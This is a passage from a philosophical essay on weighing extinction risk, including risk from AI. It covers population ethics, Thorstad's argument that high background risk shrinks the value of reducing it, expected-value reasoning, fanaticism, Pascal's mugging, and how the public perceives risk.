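Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The reminder mostly spelled out what extinction means, and it doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad, which supports this conclusion. Participants who did better on a test that required resisting their first answer were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

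People who change their answer when told that a wonderful future is guaranteed are being consistent, because such a future changes what extinction would destroy. The rise in the last row of the table is therefore not a framing error. Even after the reminder, half of the British participants didn't find extinction uniquely bad. Some may have doubted that humanity would recover or that the future would be good, and others may have thought that people who never exist lose nothing.

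Most of the people devoted to reducing existential risk agreed with Parfit, but their agreement is weak evidence that he was right. Schubert and colleagues recruited them through effective altruism groups and mailing lists, where Parfit's argument is well known, and only 28 of them answered the basic version of the second question.

### Eight thousand lives or ten billion

Multiplication corrects scope insensitivity, but we must first decide whose lives to count. Häggström's figure of 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone counts only people alive today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that humanity's future could contain at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. He supposes that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, which at 100 years per life gives 10⁹ × 10⁹ / 100 = 10¹⁶ lives. If all these lives count, the expected loss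 from the same risk is 0.000001 × 10¹⁶ = 10 billion lives.

The second answer is 1.25 million times the first. By comparison, the worried and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI gave probabilities of catastrophe that differed by a factor of about 170. Someone could spend years improving their estimate of the probability and still get an answer that depends mainly on whose lives they included. The advice to consider only outcomes doesn't help them choose between the two answers, because both are based only on outcomes.

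The person-affecting view, as the term is used here, counts only the interests of people who exist now. The impersonal view also counts the value of lives that may come to exist.

The best argument for the person-affecting view is that a loss has to be a loss for someone. A war that kills a woman of 30 takes decades of life from her, but it takes nothing from the great-grandchildren she would have had, because they never exist. Most people already think this way about having children. They don't believe a couple wrongs a child by deciding not to have one, even if the child would have been happy. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral.

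The best argument for the impersonal view begins with a case that the person-affecting view seems to get plainly wrong. If a company buries toxic waste cheaply, knowing that it will leak in 200 years and poison a million people, then on the person-affecting view the harm doesn't count, because none of the victims exist now.

A defender could widen the view to include the interests of anyone who will ever live. But Parfit pointed out that large decisions affect who will exist, because they change who meets whom and when couples conceive. If the company had chosen differently, perhaps none of the victims 200 years later would have existed. If their lives are worth living despite the poison, the decision made none of them worse off. To explain why the decision was still bad, we seem to need the idea that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for any particular person.

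This is only part of the case for counting 10¹⁶ lives. Someone can accept that whoever lives in 200 years should live well, and still deny that it is better for more people to live. Defenders of the impersonal view reply with the example of a child whose whole life would be agony. Almost everyone thinks that creating this child would make the world worse, even though no one would exist to feel relieved if the child were never created. If a terrible life is a reason not to create someone, it is odd for a wonderful life to be no reason to create them. This reply is strong, but accepting it can lead to a conclusion that Parfit himself called repugnant. If we simply add up well-being, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than ten billion people with excellent lives.

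People have argued about these cases for decades, and arithmetic won't settle them. The disagreement matters most when something that endangers everyone also brings large benefits to people now alive. For example, a technology might save 100 million living people but add a 0.1% chance of extinction. On the person-affecting view, the expected loss is 8 million lives, so the technology is well worth having. If 10¹⁶ future lives count, the expected loss is 10 trillion. Anyone who reports only one of these results has made a moral choice for the reader. Bostrom himself counts only existing people in his 2026 calculation of when to build superintelligence.

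### Why high risk can shrink the loss

Even on the impersonal view, a judge can't simply multiply by 10¹⁶, the number of people who could live if humanity lasted a billion years, because humanity might survive this danger and then die of another. In *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts the impersonal view for the sake of argument and works out what this possibility implies. He targets people who combine that view with high estimates of risk. People often assume that a higher risk is more important to reduce, as Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) explains.

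His simplest model gives every century the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gains v for each century it survives, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself, plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The value of the action is therefore

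(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth the same however large the risk is. If the risk is 20%, halving it raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is half a century. If the risk is 2%, halving it raises the chance by only one point, but survival is then worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again half a century. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth no more than one century of human life.

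This lowers the expected loss calculated earlier. Bostrom's figure is based on a billion people in each century. If every later century carries a 20% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to last four more centuries after surviving today's danger, which adds four billion lives. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction today then means an expected loss of 8,000 living people and 4,000 future ones, a total of 12,000 instead of 10 billion.

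Thorstad finds that the result holds under several more generous assumptions. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its distance from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century when the risk is 20% and 50 centuries when it is 0.2%. If an action could cut the risk by a tenth in every century forever, it would still be worth only five-ninths of a century at a risk of 20%. In both cases, reducing the risk is worth less when the risk is higher.

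On the person-affecting view, however, a high risk makes reducing it more valuable. A catastrophe would kill the eight billion people alive now whether or not humanity would otherwise have lasted another million years. Halving a 20% risk saves 800 million of them on average, and halving a 2% risk saves 80 million.

### If the danger is temporary

But the risk may fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" between learning to destroy themselves and learning to control that power. If humanity is in such a period, surviving it could lead to a very long and safe future.

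Thorstad agrees that this could restore the enormous value. He considers a risk of 20% per century that lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries, or 160 if the later risk is only 0.01%. But if the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the value falls back to a tenth of a century in both cases, because humanity would almost certainly die before reaching safety. He compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying each day for a weekend with someone who faces it for a year. The first person should do everything possible to survive, while the second might do better to enjoy the time left.

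So the reply needs a short dangerous period followed by a very low risk, and Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting both. Some people hope that humanity will grow wiser, perhaps by uniting. He replies that if a country with 5% of the world's population acted for everyone, it would have only 20 times as many people to protect, and he thinks the risk must fall by much more than that. Others expect richer societies to spend more on safety, but safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it.

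A better reason is that some dangers come only once. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts nuclear war, which remains possible as long as the weapons exist, with the arrival of superintelligent AI. If people survive that arrival, or if superintelligence is impossible, they may not face the same risk in every later century. A well-behaved superintelligence might even protect them from other dangers. The essay puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%, though its author calls this a subjective judgement in the comments.

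The essay also objects to using a single rate of risk when nobody knows the true one, because a middling rate greatly understates the chance of a long future. At a risk of 0.1% per year, humanity has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. At 0.01% per year, the chance is 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally plausible should average the two chances of survival, which gives about 18%. Averaging the rates first would give less than 1%.

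The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that the time of perils doesn't have to be probable to matter. If cutting this century's risk by a tenth has a 1% chance of being worth 160 centuries, as in Thorstad's most favourable case, and a 99% chance of being worth only a tenth of a century, its expected value is 0.01 × 160 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 1.7 centuries. This is 17 times its value without the favourable case.

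*Epistemics (Part 10)* (Thorstad, 2025) answers that nobody is entitled to assume the 1% probability. The favourable case, the time of perils, requires risk to be very high now, to fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and to stay low for perhaps a million years. Anyone can invent other futures with huge stakes, such as one in which everybody must listen to endless Christmas carols, and most of these deserve hardly any probability. Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that he had used 1% only as an illustration, and that the carol scenario is far less credible than the time of perils.

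Yetter-Chappell is right that showing a hypothesis is unproven doesn't make its probability negligible, but Thorstad is also right that someone then has to argue for a probability. The argument about one-off dangers seems to justify a non-negligible probability, at least for AI. But anyone who multiplies by 10¹⁶ should first say how likely humanity is to last that long, and why the danger they warn about won't return.

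### What an imagined loss can reveal

All these calculations require someone to supply v, the value of a century of human life. Feelings are a poor measure of quantity, but they may still help people notice what makes a century worth having.

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1979 that people often learn what they value only when they see it threatened. Someone may give no thought to honesty until a friend deceives them. But nobody has experienced the end of humanity, and the fate of people who don't yet exist doesn't frighten us the way a danger to ourselves does. Jonas concluded that we have a duty to imagine such a loss and then make ourselves feel a fear that fits it.

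Jonas starts from a similar point to Slovic but proposes a different remedy. Slovic thinks moral feelings are too unreliable to produce a proper response to mass murder, so he turns to moral argument and international law. Jonas wants people to work on the feeling itself. His advice is useful for finding what a valuation has omitted, so long as nobody treats the fear as evidence of how likely the catastrophe is. Anyone who follows it should imagine the losses that caution could cause with equal care. Someone who pictures the last human child when thinking about AI should also picture a patient who dies waiting for a cure that AI might have found.

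Samuel Scheffler used imagined extinction more systematically in lectures published in 2013. He asked readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after their death. He expected most of them to be horrified and to lose interest in much of what they now do. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in work that would take decades to help anyone. Scheffler also considered a world in which everyone becomes infertile, so that humanity ends without anyone dying violently or early. He thought people would still lose heart. He inferred that much of what we value in our own lives depends on our confidence that others, including strangers, will live after us.

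One objection is that Scheffler is predicting these reactions, and people may be bad at imagining how they would feel. People already know that humanity will end some day, and most don't despair. Scheffler answered that people might reasonably be untroubled by an end in the remote future and devastated by one that comes soon. The survey by Coleman and colleagues gives him some support. Its American participants gave the loss of all human progress as one of the strongest reasons why extinction would be bad, along with the pain of those who die.

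If Scheffler is right, extinction would be worse than eight billion separate deaths even on the person-affecting view, because people alive now have a stake in what happens after they die. But their stake doesn't grow in proportion to the number of future lives. The cancer researcher, for example, needs there to be patients in 50 years, but learning that there will be none in a billion years would hardly weaken their conviction.

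## Combining probability and loss: expected value and its rivals

Two people can agree on how likely extinction is, how bad it would be and whose lives count, and still disagree about what to do. They also need a rule for ranking options that each have several possible outcomes, and the advice to care only about outcomes doesn't include one. Without giving any weight to feelings, rights or promises, one of them might rank options by expected value while the other prefers the option with the least bad worst case.

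Most people who use the outcomes-only method choose expected value. Their two main arguments for it concern consistency and the long run.

### What the consistency argument proves

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the best known of the representation theorems. These theorems show that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions must rank gambles as if maximising the expected amount of something. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions come to four:

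- the person can compare any two gambles;
- if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C (transitivity);
- if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B (continuity);
- if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that might yield A to an otherwise identical gamble that might yield B (independence).

The proof converts every gamble into an equally good gamble between the best and worst outcomes. For example, a minister might consider three futures: lasting peace, a war that kills half the world, and extinction. She gives peace a score of 1 and extinction 0. She finds the war exactly as bad as a gamble with a 90% chance of peace and a 10% chance of extinction, so the war scores 0.9. One of her policies has a 50% chance of peace and a 50% chance of war. Independence lets her replace the war with the equally good gamble, so the policy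 is as good as a 95% chance of peace (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) and a 5% chance of extinction. She can convert every policy this way and choose the one with the highest chance of peace, which is also the one with the highest expected score.

Economists call these scores utilities. The scores describe the minister's preferences between gambles, and the theorem doesn't tie them to the number of lives lost. If she counted only living people, the war would be half as bad as extinction and would score 0.5. Her score of 0.9 also meets the four conditions, as would 0.2. The theorem therefore supports maximising expected utility. Maximising expected value requires the further assumption that utility rises in proportion to value, much as Yudkowsky had to assume that each further life saved matters as much as the last.

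### Why the long run doesn't help with extinction

The other argument is that maximising expected value works well over time. Hayden Wilkinson (2020) explains in *In defense of fanaticism* that someone who takes the same gamble often enough will almost certainly get an average result close to its expected value. An insurer relies on this when it sells a million policies.

The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once and make few large decisions, so their luck may never even out. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force when people choose for themselves. But how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by different people, and if all of them maximise expected value, their good and bad luck should roughly balance.

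That is a fair reply for donors who fund thousands of separate medical projects. It fails for gambles on extinction because those gambles aren't separate. The first loss ends the series for everybody, including people making other gambles, and leaves no later gambles to offset it.

### Double or nothing with the world

In 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen put a version of this problem to Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and described himself as a fairly pure utilitarian. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, from the podcast Conversations with Tyler, Bankman-Fried says he feels very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means judging by expected value alone. Cowen then asks whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears,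 and whether he would keep playing it double or nothing.

One round has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 worlds, which is more than the one world he already has. If he wins, playing again still has a higher expected value than stopping. Over ten rounds, the expected value rises to 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22 worlds. But anything survives only if he wins all ten, and the chance of that is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840. The expected value comes entirely from that small chance of ending up with 1,024 worlds. Over 100 rounds, the expected value is about 7.2 worlds, and the chance that anything survives is about 6 in 10³⁰. A player who never stops is certain to lose everything, even though each decision to continue raises the expected value.

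When Cowen suggested that this would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead end in "an enormously valuable existence". He added that a second Earth might not double the value if people would have colonised it anyway, and that a player might not know that the game worked as described. Both are good reasons to refuse a real offer, but Cowen had asked him to set them aside.

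Someone who maximises expected value can refuse even the pure version if she counts only people who exist now. The second Earth would not benefit them, and the gamble would kill an expected 3.9 billion of them (0.49 × 8 billion). The bet is attractive only to someone who also thinks that creating a new world full of people is as good as keeping this one.

A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud at FTX. In *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, Cowen (2024) relayed a report that the judge had described him as "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth". The judge added that the customers' money was not Bankman-Fried's to use. That would be true whatever rule he followed, so the fraud doesn't refute expected value, and the game is a better objection to it.

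### A tiny chance against a million lives

Repeated play made the chance of survival in Cowen's game tiny, but a single choice can also involve a tiny probability. For example, one project might be certain to save a million lives, while another has a one-in-a-trillion (10⁻¹²) chance of saving 10²⁰ lives. The second has an expected value of 10⁻¹² × 10²⁰ = 100 million lives, a hundred times that of the first, so it ranks higher. Someone who tried it once a second would wait about 32,000 years on average for it to work, and each attempt would mean giving up the million lives the first project would have saved.

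Fanaticism, in the technical sense, is the thesis that any sure good is worse than some tiny probability of a large enough good. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets, which will certainly save one life, or on research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives. Someone who maximises expected value, and thinks more happy lives are always better, must fund the research even if the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

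Pascal's mugging is the same problem told as a story. It is named after Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that a chance of eternal life outweighs any worldly sacrifice that religious belief requires. Yudkowsky thought of the puzzle, and Nick Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something far more valuable. Pascal thinks this extremely unlikely, so the mugger raises his offer until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

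One reply is that larger promises are less believable, so Pascal's estimate of the chance that the mugger will deliver should fall at least as fast as the offer rises. Karnofsky's method of shrinking rough estimates has a similar effect. This reply may well be right about the mugger. But fanaticism concerns a fixed probability, and a person who accepts that the chance is 10⁻¹² still has to decide whether 10²⁰ lives would be enough to justify the gamble.

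The problem can arise without a mugger. Häggström notes that some of Bostrom's estimates of the future population are so large that even a 10⁻³⁰ risk of extinction means an expected loss of trillions of lives. He thinks crossing a street carries a greater risk than 10⁻³⁰ of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. Staying at home might start such a chain too. Nobody could compare these two risks, but a person who took the expected losses literally would have to do so before going out.

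### The devil's fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every way of avoiding fanaticism has drawbacks, whether or not a person believes in expected value. Fanaticism alone is therefore not enough reason to reject expected value.

They imagine someone on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and she accepts again, because ten times as much life seems well worth a 0.1% cut in her chances. After 50,000 trades, her ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but works with probability below 10⁻²¹, and she dies that night.

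Every trade looked like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks much worse than the first. She has three ways out:

- She can accept that the last ticket is better. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is almost the same as fanaticism.
- She can refuse one of the trades, however much extra life the devil offers. This is timidity.
- She can say that each ticket is better than the one before but deny that the last is better than the first. This means giving up transitivity.

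Beckstead and Thomas don't favour the third option, and they leave most of the debate about it to others. One well-known difficulty is that a person with such preferences might pay a little for each trade and then pay again to get her first ticket back.

A second example makes timidity harder to defend, although it sounds like common sense. A raffle has a 10% chance of setting off a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000, except that in 1% of the cases where it goes off, it will save only 999. That seems an obvious improvement. A further change makes it save 100,000, or 998 in the bad cases. Each step multiplies the usual number of lives saved by ten and reduces the number saved in the bad cases by one. After 1,000 steps, the mechanism has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person may have to say that this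 is no better than the original 10% chance of saving 1,000, although she could not point to a step that made it worse.

### An argument from the Bronze Age

Wilkinson goes further and argues that people who reject fanaticism end up with conflicting judgments. His argument uses two principles that are weaker than maximizing expected value. The first is that adding the same known amount of value to every outcome never changes which of two options is better. The second, stochastic dominance, is that an option is better if it is at least as likely as the other to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels.

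Suppose a woman thinks that a 1% chance of saving lives, however many, is no better than saving one life for certain. She cares about the total value of everything that ever happens, including life in the Indus Valley during the Bronze Age, which she can't affect and knows little about.

1. If she knew exactly how well life had gone there, she would add that amount to both options. By the first principle, she would still not prefer the gamble. This is true whatever the amount.
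2. She doesn't know the amount. Saving one life for certain lifts the total to any given level only if history falls short of that level by no more than one life. If her uncertainty is very wide, the chance of such a near miss might be 0.1%.
3. The gamble lifts the total to that level if it pays off and history falls short by almost any amount, because the prize is so large. If there is a 50% chance that history falls short, the chance that the gamble makes the difference is 1% × 50% = 0.5%.
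4. The gamble is therefore more likely to get the total to that level. For some kinds of uncertainty, the same holds at every level, so by the second principle the gamble is better.

She must prefer the gamble now, even though she knows that learning everything about the Indus Valley would make her give up that preference, whatever she learned. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. She could avoid this by dropping the first principle, but then facts about the Bronze Age would help determine which option is better today.

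The argument requires enormous uncertainty. In Wilkinson's construction, the spread must be at least the sure benefit divided by the small probability. When a sure million lives is weighed against a 10⁻¹² chance, the spread must be at least 10¹⁸ lives. Nobody is that unsure about one ancient civilisation, but people may be that unsure about life in the whole universe. Wilkinson cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who argues that reasonable uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is wide enough for many gambles with chances as low as one in a billion, and probably lower.

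Fanatics have a very similar problem. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of saving two lives, a 1/4 chance of saving four, a 1/8 chance of saving eight, and so on for ever. Each possibility adds one life to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, although every possible result is finite. If a fanatic holds one such gamble, then however many lives it saves, she will wish she had a second, unplayed one instead. Yet before she learns the result, the two gambles are exactly alike. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any reckless person faces some version of this problem, even if she rejects expected value.

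They also argue that a reckless person will prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Her descendants might become almost certain that infinite value is impossible and still spend nearly everything looking for it, when they could have built a utopia. Bankman-Fried himself told Cowen that the mathematics works nicely only while the numbers are finite. So I don't think either side wins on consistency, however much weight one gives the Bronze Age argument.

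### Four ways to refuse, and their costs

Someone who wants to avoid fanaticism can change the rule in several ways. The table applies expected value and four rival rules to one round of Cowen's game and to the choice between the two projects.

| Rule | One round of double or nothing | A sure million lives, or a 10⁻¹² chance of 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | Play | Take the gamble |
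| Ignore chances below 1 in 10,000 | Play | Save the million |
| Let value level off at about ten billion lives | Refuse | Save the million |
| Square the chance of doing better | Refuse | Save the million |
| Compare only the worst cases | Refuse | Save the million |

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, and Monton defends a modern version. The naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day.

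The simple version, which ignores any outcome whose probability is below a threshold, fails because any outcome can be divided into less probable ones. A 50% chance of ten happy years consists of countless precise ways those years could go, each with a probability below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring only the extreme best and worst ends of the range of outcomes. But the revised rule still changes abruptly at the threshold. A chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ lives counts for less than a very slightly higher chance of creating one.

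Repeated risks also add up. A person using Buffon's line would accept each round of Cowen's game if offered one at a time, but would refuse 14 rounds offered together, because the chance of surviving all 14 is below 1 in 10,000. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI, because AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns of a similar problem if such a limit is applied to each new model separately. After 35 releases at 2% each, the chance of survival would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

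If value is bounded, additional lives eventually add almost nothing, so no prize can be large enough to justify pursuing a one-in-a-trillion chance of it. But the value of helping people now then depends on how much good already exists elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas object that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could not become trivial just because things went well in distant galaxies long ago.

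Putting a limit on how bad an outcome can be is worse, because it seems to turn scope insensitivity into a principle. If deaths stopped adding much to the loss after the first billion, a government should prefer a 50% chance of killing all eight billion people to the certain death of one billion. The gamble would risk extinction, and its expected death toll would be four billion.

**Risk-weighting.** The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks a reasonable person may care about how a gamble's outcomes are spread out as well as their average. In her theory, a person starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability. A cautious person might square the probability. The 51% chance of two worlds then gets a weight of 0.26 and is worth 0.52 worlds to that person, who therefore keeps the one world they have. Weighting probabilities this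 way violates the independence condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which Buchak thinks people may reasonably reject.

Buchak's theory still allows fanaticism, but only for larger payoffs. Squaring the probability turns 10⁻¹² into 10⁻²⁴, so the chance of saving 10²⁰ lives is worth almost nothing. But if the payoff rises to 10³¹ lives, the chance is worth 10 million lives and again outweighs the sure million.

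Surprisingly, caution of this kind can also favor extinction over survival, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew pointed out in 2022, because extinction isn't the worst case if the future could contain enormous suffering. Suppose survival has a 60% chance of leading to a good future worth 100 and a 40% chance of leading to a miserable one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 20. Someone who squares probabilities starts at −100 and adds 0.36 times the 200-point gap between the two futures, which gives −28, so she should prefer extinction. With a 90% chance of a good future, the result is −100 + 0.81 × 200 = 62, so she should prefer survival. Her choice therefore depends on how likely a miserable future is, and few estimates of existential risk include that figure.

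The simplest precautionary rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. On its own, this rule is nearly useless for judging extinction risks, because almost every option, including doing nothing, leaves some chance of extinction. Sunstein has similarly objected that strong versions of the precautionary principle, which forbid any action that might be dangerous, also forbid inaction and so give no guidance. He accepts a narrower rule for some catastrophes whose probabilities nobody knows, if the precautions aren't too costly.

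In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner described when it makes sense to judge options only by their worst case. He took three conditions from John Rawls: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. He added that the threats must be realistic, which excludes Pascal's mugging. These conditions are sensible, but they seldom all hold for a technology with large benefits. For example, a patient whom AI might cure does care about gains beyond what caution guarantees.

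### Is the recoil from fanaticism evidence?

Each rival has drawbacks, but most people find it monstrous to let a million people die for a one-in-a-trillion chance. Wilkinson thinks they should distrust that reaction, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In other studies, many people ignored even a 1% risk, which is ten billion times larger than one in a trillion. They treated an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk, or would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

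Beckstead and Thomas suggest another cause. In real life, anyone who hears about an astronomical prize should wonder whether they are being tricked or hallucinating. People may carry this suspicion into a thought experiment that rules out any trick.

These debunking arguments have some force, but they also apply to the intuitions on the other side. When the devil offers to replace 10⁴⁰ years with 10⁴¹, the trade seems obviously good, though nobody can picture either period. People learned from dealing with ordinary amounts of money and food that ten times as much is well worth a slightly lower chance of getting it. If they can't trust their reaction to the last ticket, it is hard to see why they should trust their reaction to the trades that led to it.

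Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that the intuitions against fanaticism are appealing but that nobody can satisfy them in full generality. He prefers an intermediate position that doesn't require fanaticism and allows a person to decline to rank a sure good against a long shot.

Being unsure which theory is right may not keep a person from being reckless. Beckstead and Thomas show that if she combines moral theories by expected utility, giving any weight to a reckless theory makes her reckless. For example, she might be 99% sure that value levels off and 1% sure that it doesn't. If both theories agree about the value of the sure million, then even after she divides the long shot's value by a hundred, a prize of 10²² lives still makes it the better choice. This could be a reason to be reckless, but it seems at least as good a reason not to combine moral theories in this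 way. Some philosophers think she should instead follow the theory she finds most likely.

In judging a real risk, the recoil is useful mainly as a warning that the stated probability may be wrong. A claimed probability of 10⁻¹² is almost always smaller than the chance that the argument behind it is mistaken, so the recoil is often justified in practice, even if it proves little about a hypothetical case where the probability is known to be correct.

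### Is worrying about AI a Pascal's mugging?

People at a conference of effective altruists told the journalist Dylan Matthews that reducing the risk from AI was enormously important even if the chance of success was arbitrarily small. He later objected that nobody could tell whether that chance was 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻⁵⁰.

*A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers that Yudkowsky presented the mugging as an unsolved puzzle, never as a reason to act. It also points out that Matthews's reasons for being uncertain about AI are not reasons to think the chance of success is anywhere near 10⁻¹⁵. That is right, though the essay goes too far in suggesting that uncertain people should move their guesses closer to 50%. If success requires five separate things, each with a 50% chance, the overall chance is about 3%, which is still far too high to count as a mugging.

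The Pascal objection to worrying about AI at all fails if the risk is several per cent. The median AI scientist in the 2023 survey gave 5%, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% is nearly four billion times larger than one in a trillion. People insure their houses against smaller dangers. A critic who says these estimates are far too high is disputing the evidence rather than raising the Pascal objection.

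The charge is harder to dismiss when it concerns one person's effect on the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that spending $10 billion on safety would reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and that every dollar helped equally. A donation of $1,000 would then reduce it by one in a billion. Counting only the eight billion people alive, that saves eight lives on average, while the same sum spent on mosquito nets, at $3,500 per child saved, would save about 0.3. If safety work were a hundred times less effective, the donation would save 0.08 lives and the nets would be better. Including 10¹⁶ future lives would make the donation look better than the nets in both cases, but a donor should then start to suspect a Pascal's mugging, because the result would depend entirely on a guess about effectiveness and a very large population.

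The essay quotes Rob Wiblin, a speaker at the conference, who compares such work to volunteering in an American presidential campaign. He puts one volunteer's chance of swinging the result between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and says he has never heard anyone reject campaigning because it combines a low probability with a high payoff. The donor's one-in-a-billion chance is a hundred times smaller than his lowest estimate, but the comparison still helps because it suggests adding up the effects of everyone in the same position. Together, volunteers can decide an election. On the figures above, ten million donors who gave $1,000 each would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, whereas ten million people who handed their wallets to muggers would almost certainly get nothing back.

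This test applies only if the donors' combined effect is real. A commenter on the essay asked for evidence that people have a credible chance of altering the outcome. Without such a chance, there is no large effect for a donor to share in. Given such evidence, a donor who ignores their own share because it is tiny makes the same mistake as the player who accepts 14 rounds one at a time. If every donor reasoned that way, nobody would pay for the reduction in risk.

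*Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of a paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, explains that many people doubt arguments about the far future because they distrust any theory in which tiny chances of enormous value decide what to do. Kosonen accepts that ignoring those chances would protect people from the mugger, but she argues that the far future could matter most even then. Whoever runs a leading AI company has even less reason to dismiss extinction risk as too improbable. If one of their decisions could change that risk by a tenth of a percentage point, the probability is 1 in 1,000, which is above Buffon's line and equal to eight million expected deaths among people now alive.

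## Asking who bears the risk and who agreed to it

The outcomes-only method counts eight million expected deaths the same whether the people in danger accepted the risk or never heard of it. Most people judge risks differently, which helps explain Slovic's finding that the public and experts roughly agree on how many people a technology kills each year but not on how risky it is.

In *Rating the Risks*, three groups of lay people and a group of experts ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. The researchers could find death figures for 25 of them. The experts' ratings followed those figures closely, and the lay ratings only moderately. Two of the lay groups ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the experts ranked it much lower.

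Some of this gap came from a disagreement about facts. When the researchers asked how much worse a disastrous year would be than an average one, almost 40% of people gave answers for nuclear power that implied more than 10,000 deaths. An official safety study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 immediate deaths.

Lay people's death estimates were also only roughly right, so experts are still the better source for a death toll. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that people thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many.

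The rest of the gap seems to come from features of a risk that a death toll leaves out. In 1969, Chauncey Starr compared the risks and benefits of common activities and concluded that, for the same benefit, the public accepts about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that people's willingness to accept a risk also depends on how familiar and controllable it is, whether it could cause a catastrophe, and how fairly its harms and benefits are distributed.

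These surveys can't easily show which feature people care about, because the hazards people call voluntary are mostly ones they also call controllable and well known. Some critics drew the more political conclusion that quarrels about "risk" are really about who gets the benefits and whether the institutions making the decisions deserve to make them.

### Which of these concerns the total already covers

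A survey can show which features of a risk people weigh, but not whether they should weigh them. One way to test whether a feature matters in itself is to imagine two risks with exactly the same outcomes that differ only in that feature.

| Feature | How it affects outcomes | What remains if the outcomes are the same |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity | The estimate of the risk is more likely to be wrong. | Nothing |
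| Catastrophic potential | A disaster can destroy whatever people would have used to recover from it. | Little |
| Lack of control | People can't reduce the danger themselves. | Some loss of say over one's own life |
| Involuntariness | People can't avoid a risk that is a bad bargain for them. | Nobody asked them |
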